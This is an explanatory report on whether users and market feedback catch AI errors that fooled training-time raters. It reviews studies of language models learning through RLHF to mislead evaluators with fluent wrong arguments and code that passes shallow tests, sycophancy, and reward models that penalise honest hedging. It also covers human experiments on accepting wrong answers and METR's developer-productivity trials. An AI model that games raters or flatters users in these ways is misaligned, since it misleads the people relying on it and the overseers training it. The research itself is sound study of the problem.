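# Whether users and market feedback catch AI errors that fooled training-time raters

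## What would it mean for deployment to catch an error that raters missed?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. They then train it further on judgments of its answers, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training-time raters are the people who supply these judgments and the models that sometimes stand in for them. Raters sometimes approve wrong answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers after the developer releases it.

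Deployment feedback is any information about a model's faults that comes from its use after release. Many people use a released model, some of them for work in which errors cost money. Users who notice bad answers may complain, switch to a competitor or sue, and the developer may then repair the model. Several separate things have to happen in sequence for this feedback to correct a rater's mistake.

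### How a judgment becomes a reward

In the usual arrangement a rater reads a request with two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such picks and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

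If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one, and if answer A leads by one point, they prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores, using the score as the reward signal. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' judgments, so right answers score higher if raters can tell right from wrong, and otherwise the score favors whatever swayed them.

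According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model being trained receives only a single number with no breakdown. A clear, polite answer that is wrong can beat a clumsy one that is right, and the record of the comparison doesn't show why.

Developers still use human judgments to improve current models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by experienced professionals and, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A user can therefore be both a customer and a source of training data.

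The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common sources of error in preference data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for a related bias in five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, by putting a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers to test questions. All five models ranked a hedged wrong answer below the same wrong answer stated flatly, whereas a sensible scorer would rank it above. When the hedge was in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking out that answer fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores rewards it for dropping the hedge, which might have prompted a user to check the answer.

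Flattery works in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. The resulting tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Efforts to remove a bias can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, which had been trained not to favour long answers, now penalise length enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

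A fault that raters fail to mark down, so that training leaves it in place or strengthens it, is a rater-fooling error.

### The experiment of Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) quantified this worry. They distinguished whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time judges it correct, and how it scores on the automatic measure that stands in for that person during training. Training raises the automatic score by design, and they asked whether correctness rises too or only human approval.

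The study used two tasks and two small models of about seven billion parameters. In question answering, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. The study tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a couple of simple tests of their own.

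Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions for each of two tasks, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

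| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Guessing between two options gives a 50% error rate, so the arguments left evaluators, who erred 58.5% of the time, worse off than if they had guessed. Laziness doesn't explain these errors, because people used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

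The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the invented evidence looked authoritative and the arguments were consistent. Wrong programs now passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote, and they were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

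In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later reported serious problems in the code. During question-answering training, the reward model never received the passage, and the language model received only its opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, this excerpt was too short to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. Without the necessary text, a model can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, gave both models the whole passage, and added an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward climb while correctness fell.

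Their rerun is also limited, since it covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward still did not rise at the expense of correctness. Their summary attributes the effect entirely to the missing text, but this result means the change of model or instructions must also have contributed. On programming, they found that roughly a third of the problem statements were cut off, though in the LessWrong version of the critique they add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result there. In a reply included in that version, Wen's side says that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read long documents, and that truncation is common in popular training software.

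The human half of the experiment still seems sound. Capable readers who had three minutes to judge fluent arguments for wrong answers accepted about two thirds of them, and a fault in the training code doesn't change that. But the 2024 figures are now weak evidence of how often a competently run training process produces a model that argues so persuasively for wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval rewards misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback (OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update is the best-known case). *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence in the same direction, though it is not a replication. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading by way of true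 statements) all became more frequent on one of its benchmarks.

### The detection chain

Suppose a model leaves training with an error of this kind. Between the error and its repair lies a detection chain:

1. Somebody notices that the answer is wrong.
2. That person recognises the model as the source, rather than a badly put question, a colleague's slip or an outdated document.
3. The person reports it somewhere the developer will look.
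4. The developer confirms the report and traces the fault to the model.
5. The developer corrects the model.

Invented numbers can illustrate how many errors drop out at each step. Suppose a model gives 10,000 wrong answers and users notice 30% of them, or 3,000. If 5% of those lead to a report, the developer receives 150 reports. The 5% allows for users who blame something else and users who don't bother to report the error. If the developer traces half of the reports to the model, it has identified 75 errors, or 0.75% of the total, and still has to repair them.

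Because the shares multiply, improving only one of them helps less than one might hope. If users noticed every error and nothing else changed, the developer would get 250 confirmed reports out of 10,000.

Whether 75 confirmed reports is a low number depends on how the errors cluster, because developers repair faults, and a single fault can produce thousands of wrong answers. If each error independently has a 0.75% chance of leading to a confirmed report, a fault that causes 1,000 errors is almost certain to be reported at least once. The chance is about 53% for a fault that causes 100 errors and about 7% for one that causes ten. Under this assumption, deployment is fairly good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones.

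However, this arithmetic assumes that users notice 30% of errors of every kind. They probably notice a smaller share of the errors that fooled raters, since those errors already got past people whose job was to look for them. If users notice only 3%, a fault that causes 100 errors has a 7% chance of producing at least one confirmed report, instead of 53%. One report may not persuade anybody that there is a pattern.

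### What users have that raters lack

There are reasons to hope for a higher figure. A rater may have three minutes to judge an answer, while a user can use it for weeks. Users also see the consequences of errors, such as when a program crashes or the tax office rejects a form. Some users know far more about the subject than any rater the developer could hire. There are also so many users that only a few need to notice an error.

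Deployment can catch errors that raters missed mainly because users see the consequences of acting on an AI's advice, which can expose an error that no amount of reading would. *RLHS* (2025) builds a training method on this idea. A real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a model simulates the outcome. Only then does the user or a stand-in rate the advice. The paper argues that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising expectations, whereas ratings given in hindsight depend on whether the purchase met the need. It also shows why this advantage may be lost. To its authors' knowledge, the feedback used to train consultancy chatbots covers the conversation and not how the decision turned out. A user who rates the advice before the product arrives gives the developer no more information than a rater would.

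However, a confident tone can persuade users just as it persuades raters. Users usually see only one answer, so they can't compare it with another to spot contradictions. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage in front of them and earned a bonus for judging correctly, whereas users have no duty to check an answer and often ask because they don't know the subject. Sycophancy may also mislead users more than raters, because a sycophantic answer affirms the user's own beliefs. How these factors balance out is an empirical question, which experiments on users' detection of errors address directly.

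### Which errors count as raters' misses

Some faults that surface after release never fooled raters. Some are product bugs, such as when a search tool fetches the wrong document, a server setting garbles the output, or an update drops half of a long file before the model reads it. In these cases the fault arose in the software around the model, and raters may have judged the model itself correctly. Other errors concern matters that raters never saw, such as a local building rule or a question in a language that the rating team didn't cover.

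There is no sharp line between errors that raters never saw and errors that fooled them. A reward model scores every answer produced in training, including answers that no person has judged, so it applies raters' preferences to them too. If raters reward confident answers to history questions, the trained model may well answer the question about the building rule just as confidently. The raters would then have helped make an error convincing without ever seeing it.

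Showing the faulty answer to raters under the original conditions, to see whether they approve it, would be a simple way to sort these cases properly, but this test is rarely available. Even with full access to the code, researchers may disagree about what caused a result. Wen and colleagues interpreted their result as an effect of ordinary training, while Chandna and colleagues attribute much of it to bugs. The critics became suspicious after tallying their retrained models' answers. The models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers, a pattern nobody could have seen in a single answer.

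Most evidence from deployment doesn't show whether raters would have missed the error. A complaint or court filing may establish that an answer was wrong, and sometimes that the model produced it, but it seldom shows how a rater would have judged the same answer. This tends to make deployment feedback look better at catching what raters missed than it is. Product bugs often make output look broken, so users report them readily, and a developer's record of quick repairs may consist largely of faults that a rater with three minutes would also have caught.

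## Do users notice when an AI answer is wrong?

Users don't report errors they don't notice, so deployment records can't show how many they miss. Experiments can measure this because the researcher knows which answers are wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accept varies widely, and seems to depend mostly on what they already know, how well the answer is argued, and whether anyone tells them how earlier answers turned out.

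### Experiments with known errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants solved seven short problems, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

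In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Many would have made the same mistakes alone, since people who worked without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the problems. But accuracy dropped to 31.5% on problems for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, including those where participants never consulted it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more of its wrong answers.

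Even programmers, who can check an answer by running its code, can miss errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) reports a study in which 12 programmers judged answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Each question came with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a human, and participants had 20 minutes to get through as many of eight questions as they could. They were free to search the web and test the code, and all of them tried out code from at least one answer, but they still missed about 39% of the wrong answers. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that people missed so many wrong answers while actively checking.

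Medical advice is harder for a lay reader to test. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to grade the answers. They then showed a selection to 300 lay people, split across three experiments of about 100 each. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow them. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all were plainly wrong.

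*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It recorded the brain activity of 27 people while they judged whether content was accurate or hallucinated (invented by a model). They were right in 84.29% of 120 trials. However, their whole task was to look for invented content, which people don't usually do when they read a chatbot's answer. The overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors they caught.

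### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Overall accuracy combines sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that a person catches, and specificity, the share of right answers that the person accepts.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 (5%) are wrong. The table compares four users. The rates in the second and third rows come from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which some participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The other participants received neither the reward nor the feedback. The rates in the last row, for a careful checker, are invented.

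| User | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| No reward or feedback | 20.0% | 87.6% | 10 | 118 | 84.2% |
| Reward and feedback | 42.3% | 92.2% | 21 | 74 | 89.7% |
| Careful checker (invented) | 80% | 94% | 40 | 57 | 93.3% |

A user who accepts every answer is 95% accurate but catches no errors. The careful checker catches 40 of the 50 errors but is less accurate overall, because right answers are so common that wrongly rejecting a few in every hundred outweighs the errors caught. Of the 97 answers the careful checker rejects, 57 are right, so if a developer received every rejection as a complaint, most of the complaints would be mistaken.

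The borrowed rates are only illustrative. About half the answers that participants saw in that experiment were wrong, and they would probably have been less watchful if errors had been rare.

Some reassuring figures from medicine have the same problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a model that helps pathologists interpret images of lung tissue. In 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total, pathologists were less accurate after seeing the model's output. But the total includes the cases in which the model was right, so the figure doesn't show how often pathologists resisted the model when it was wrong.

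In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only 23 of the 736 decisions (3.1%) went from right to wrong. However, there were only 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the system was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of those (35%).

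### What makes a wrong answer convincing

People often judge an answer by how well made it seems. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had met hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by poor content quality. This helps people catch clumsy errors but not polished ones. When the programmers in the Stack Overflow study explained why they had accepted wrong answers, seven of the 12 mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or solutions that were thorough and easy to read. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI's were accurate.

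In one of four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students were more likely to accept a wrong answer when an AI assistant argued for it than when it only stated it. For each student, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). After the assistant argued for the wrong option in a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students switched to it. When the assistant only displayed a line stating that the wrong option was correct, 17% switched. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, so the difference is probably due to the conversation. They had instructed the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, so these rates are likely to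 be higher than those for an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake.

Readers also have trouble telling how sure a model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers with people's estimates of the chance that each answer was right. People made their estimates after reading the answer and the model's explanation. The model's probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80% chance of being right, for example, were right closer to 80% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the model too much. The model's probabilities therefore held information about its errors that its standard explanations did not convey. Fein and colleagues found reward scores that penalise hedges, and training on them could make this worse.

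Length can also hide an error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that some wrong answers about scientific papers contained tangential background or speculation, which obscured the central mistake and made the answer harder to verify. But short wrong answers can convince people too. The AI answers in Shekar and colleagues' study averaged about 40 words and did not differ significantly in length from the doctors' answers.

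Citations seem to both help and mislead readers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the system was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one source supported its answer, as judged by a majority of the physicians, and on 65.8% when none did, so physicians had good reason to give weight to apparent support. But when the system was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported it kept a correct initial answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the cause could run partly the other way, since physicians who already find an answer persuasive may be quicker to see support for it in the source.

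The presence of citations is an even weaker sign that an answer is accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not correspond to how accurate they were.

Finally, people like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) looked at advice on conflicts with other people. In two studies, participants who used a sycophantic model rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than participants who used a less flattering one. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Advice about a quarrel can't be marked right or wrong like a reasoning problem, so this isn't a direct measure of missed errors, but it suggests that users won't mark an answer down for leaving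 out the other side. Jones and colleagues found something similar with factual questions, where flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people.

### What helps people catch errors

Users are better at noticing wrong answers when they already know something about the subject. In the first conversations of Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, when students disagreed with the assistant on questions they felt sure about, it persuaded 84% of them if it argued for the truth and 57% if it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they felt least sure about, and with no feedback on earlier answers, roughly nine in ten students adopted the assistant's view, with no detectable difference between true and false views. This is a problem for deployed chatbots, because people tend to ask them about things they don't already know.

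It is less clear whether expertise helps people notice errors. The Stack Overflow study found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, but with 12 participants it could have detected only a very strong one. Two other results can't be compared directly: physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their correct answers against wrong advice 64.6% of the time, while Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of wrong answers. The physicians' figure counts only people who had already found the right answer, and many of Shaw and Nave's participants would never have found it.

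In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, extra time did not make people less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. Half of the participants had 30 seconds per problem and the rest had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit did reduce accuracy, partly because it made people who rejected the chatbot's answer more likely to replace it with another wrong one. People who don't suspect an answer probably won't use spare time to check it.

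Running code or looking something up is a more promising way to catch errors, but only if the check is easy and tests the part of the answer that is wrong. In the Stack Overflow study, programmers often missed errors when finding them would have required setting up and running the code or reading long documentation. Ten of the 12 programmers stressed that ChatGPT's answers need to be verified before use, and some suggested letting people run the code right next to the answer.

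Money and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants also became slightly more willing to accept right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Money alone doesn't remove the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested people on hard questions chosen because they tended to make a language model invent answers. People who could consult the model were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

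Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback. In their third experiment, an assistant gave either four right answers or four wrong ones, and then argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had confidently got right. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation and half did not. Among those who talked with the assistant, these shares gave up their correct answer at the end:

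| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant. Those who received none showed no clear improvement at resisting wrong answers by the fifth in a row (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance).

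They also learned to trust the good one, and two thirds of them then accepted its wrong answer to a question they had been almost certain about. This may be the more important result for current models, which are right much more often than the models of 2023. A user who finds the first twenty answers correct has good reason to stop checking, and will then probably miss an error in the twenty-first.

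Users also rarely get quick, clear feedback outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. So for much of what people ask, they learn little about the model from acting on its answer.

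### Are real users more careful than participants?

Study participants may have little reason to care whether they are right, and some online participants barely read the questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), survey respondents whom the researchers suspected of using a language model to write their answers passed a simple comprehension check 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. Inattentive participants would make users in general look more gullible than they are. But online inattention can't explain Shaw and Nave's results, because participants in private laboratory cubicles followed wrong answers about as often (79.8%) as online participants who weren't paid for accuracy (80.0%).

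Rejections doubled when participants received pay and feedback, which is the best reason to think that users with a real stake do better. But other features of these experiments suggest that ordinary users do worse than the participants. Jones and colleagues warned their students that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. The programmers and the brain-study participants had explicit instructions to judge what they read. A user hurrying to finish a report has no such instructions and usually meets far fewer errors, so has less reason to stay alert.

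In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people chosen to represent the US population. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example by comparing it with other material online.

Records of behaviour show much less checking, at least of cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places on the results page. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also ended their browsing session on the results page more often when there was a summary (26% of visits, compared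 with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the main features of the searches.

Users who don't click through to a source may have checked the answer elsewhere, or may have asked something too trivial to check. So the 1% figure doesn't measure all checking, and it need not conflict with the survey, which asked about habits in general. But it does mean that readers will seldom catch a faulty summary by opening its source.

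Researchers have more reason to open sources, and they do so more often. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed the logs of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific work. Users clicked on a link in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool. But they seem more likely to click because a report has interested them in the papers than because they want to check it. In Asta's tool for answering scientific questions, reports that a language model graded as high quality had an average click rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for those graded as low quality. If users clicked mainly because they doubted a report, the weaker reports should have attracted more clicks.

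Asking users how often they meet errors doesn't show whether they notice them either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. The 18% could include people who had met hallucinations and missed them.

Users who notice an error may still think little of it, and those who expect such errors have little reason to report them. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes how computer science students reacted to mistakes by AI and human tutors. They rated a tutor lower after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student's AI tutor accepted an answer that had the key condition backwards. The student realised this only when the tutor then gave model answers, and called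 the mistake "expected", saying that AI doesn't remember much.

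## Can people tell whether an AI tool has made them faster?

A faulty AI tool may lose customers even if they don't spot its individual errors. Finding and fixing wrong answers takes time, so a user who couldn't list a tool's mistakes may still sense that work goes more slowly with it. If users judge their speed accurately, their decisions to renew or cancel will partly reflect errors they never reported. The best evidence comes from software development, where researchers have timed the work. In the main experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

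### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to continue their usual work on open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code.

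Each developer supplied a list of real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took about two hours each on average. When developers could use AI, they didn't have to, but most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

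Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. In this trial the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so splitting one job into three could not improve the result. They reported their own working times, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the outcome. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports.

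Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts, who had read a description of the study, were further off than the developers. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
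|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

The measured figure comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The adjustment matters because the coin flips happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. Comparing average times without the adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

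The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6 in both groups. Judging the effect of AI is harder because developers do each task only once, so they never find out how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant when they saw the correct answers, but a programmer at work gets no equivalent feedback about speed.

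### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex. A good change required a lot of unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The AI's output was often unreliable. And the developers' optimism may have led them to keep using AI when it wasn't helping.

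The developers noticed that the AI was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the labelled recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it by hand. Although they caught many faults and lost working time to them, they still concluded that the tool had saved them a fifth of their time. Users who notice errors therefore won't necessarily judge the product less favourably.

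The slowdown may not hold more widely. The trial included only sixteen developers, and the interval only just excludes no effect. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code. More practice might also help, although developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Beyond 50 hours, the trial initially seemed to show a speedup of about 25%, but this was based on one developer. A second developer later reported having understated their experience, and including their tasks brought the estimate to roughly zero.

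The small sample matters less for the gap between what people believed and what was measured. Even if AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, the most favourable end of the interval, a group that believed it had saved 20% was still off by 22 percentage points.

But people sometimes underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelancers completed a standard, self-contained exercise. Those with Copilot were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Self-reports may be wrong in either direction, so a buyer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

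### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR (2026) published results in February 2026 from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when allowed to use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

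METR writes these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", which are easy to misread. The minus signs mean that tasks took less time, so both results are for faster work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, although the estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

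Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves five minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, so the average saving is 27 minutes per task. If the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is five minutes per task.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large.

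A blogger's reanalysis of the data suggests that developers have some sense of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty, so the evidence is only suggestive. TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately favouring large effects, which raised the overall figure to 20%.

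The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, which are now several generations old, so it can't be taken as the effect of current ones. The evidence that people misjudge the effect has not been superseded in the same way, because METR's account of the second experiment does not compare what developers believed afterwards with their measured times. The developers who refused to work without AI may be right about how much it helps them, but their refusal makes that harder to check.

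### What people report in 2026

People now report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about their use of AI. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

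Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that would have taken 30 hours without AI, and the other 20 building data dashboards that would have taken 90. All of this would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the person worked three times as fast. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 30 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 60 hours of ordinary work, or 1.5 times as much as before, and the person could honestly report either number.

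The survey also gives some reasons for doubt. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about its earlier trial made them more realistic, but says they may also have overcorrected or had different work. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be skewed, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

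Records of the work don't fully solve the problem. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate that it had made the assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in value produced, because people who do some tasks ten times faster don't necessarily produce ten times as much value.

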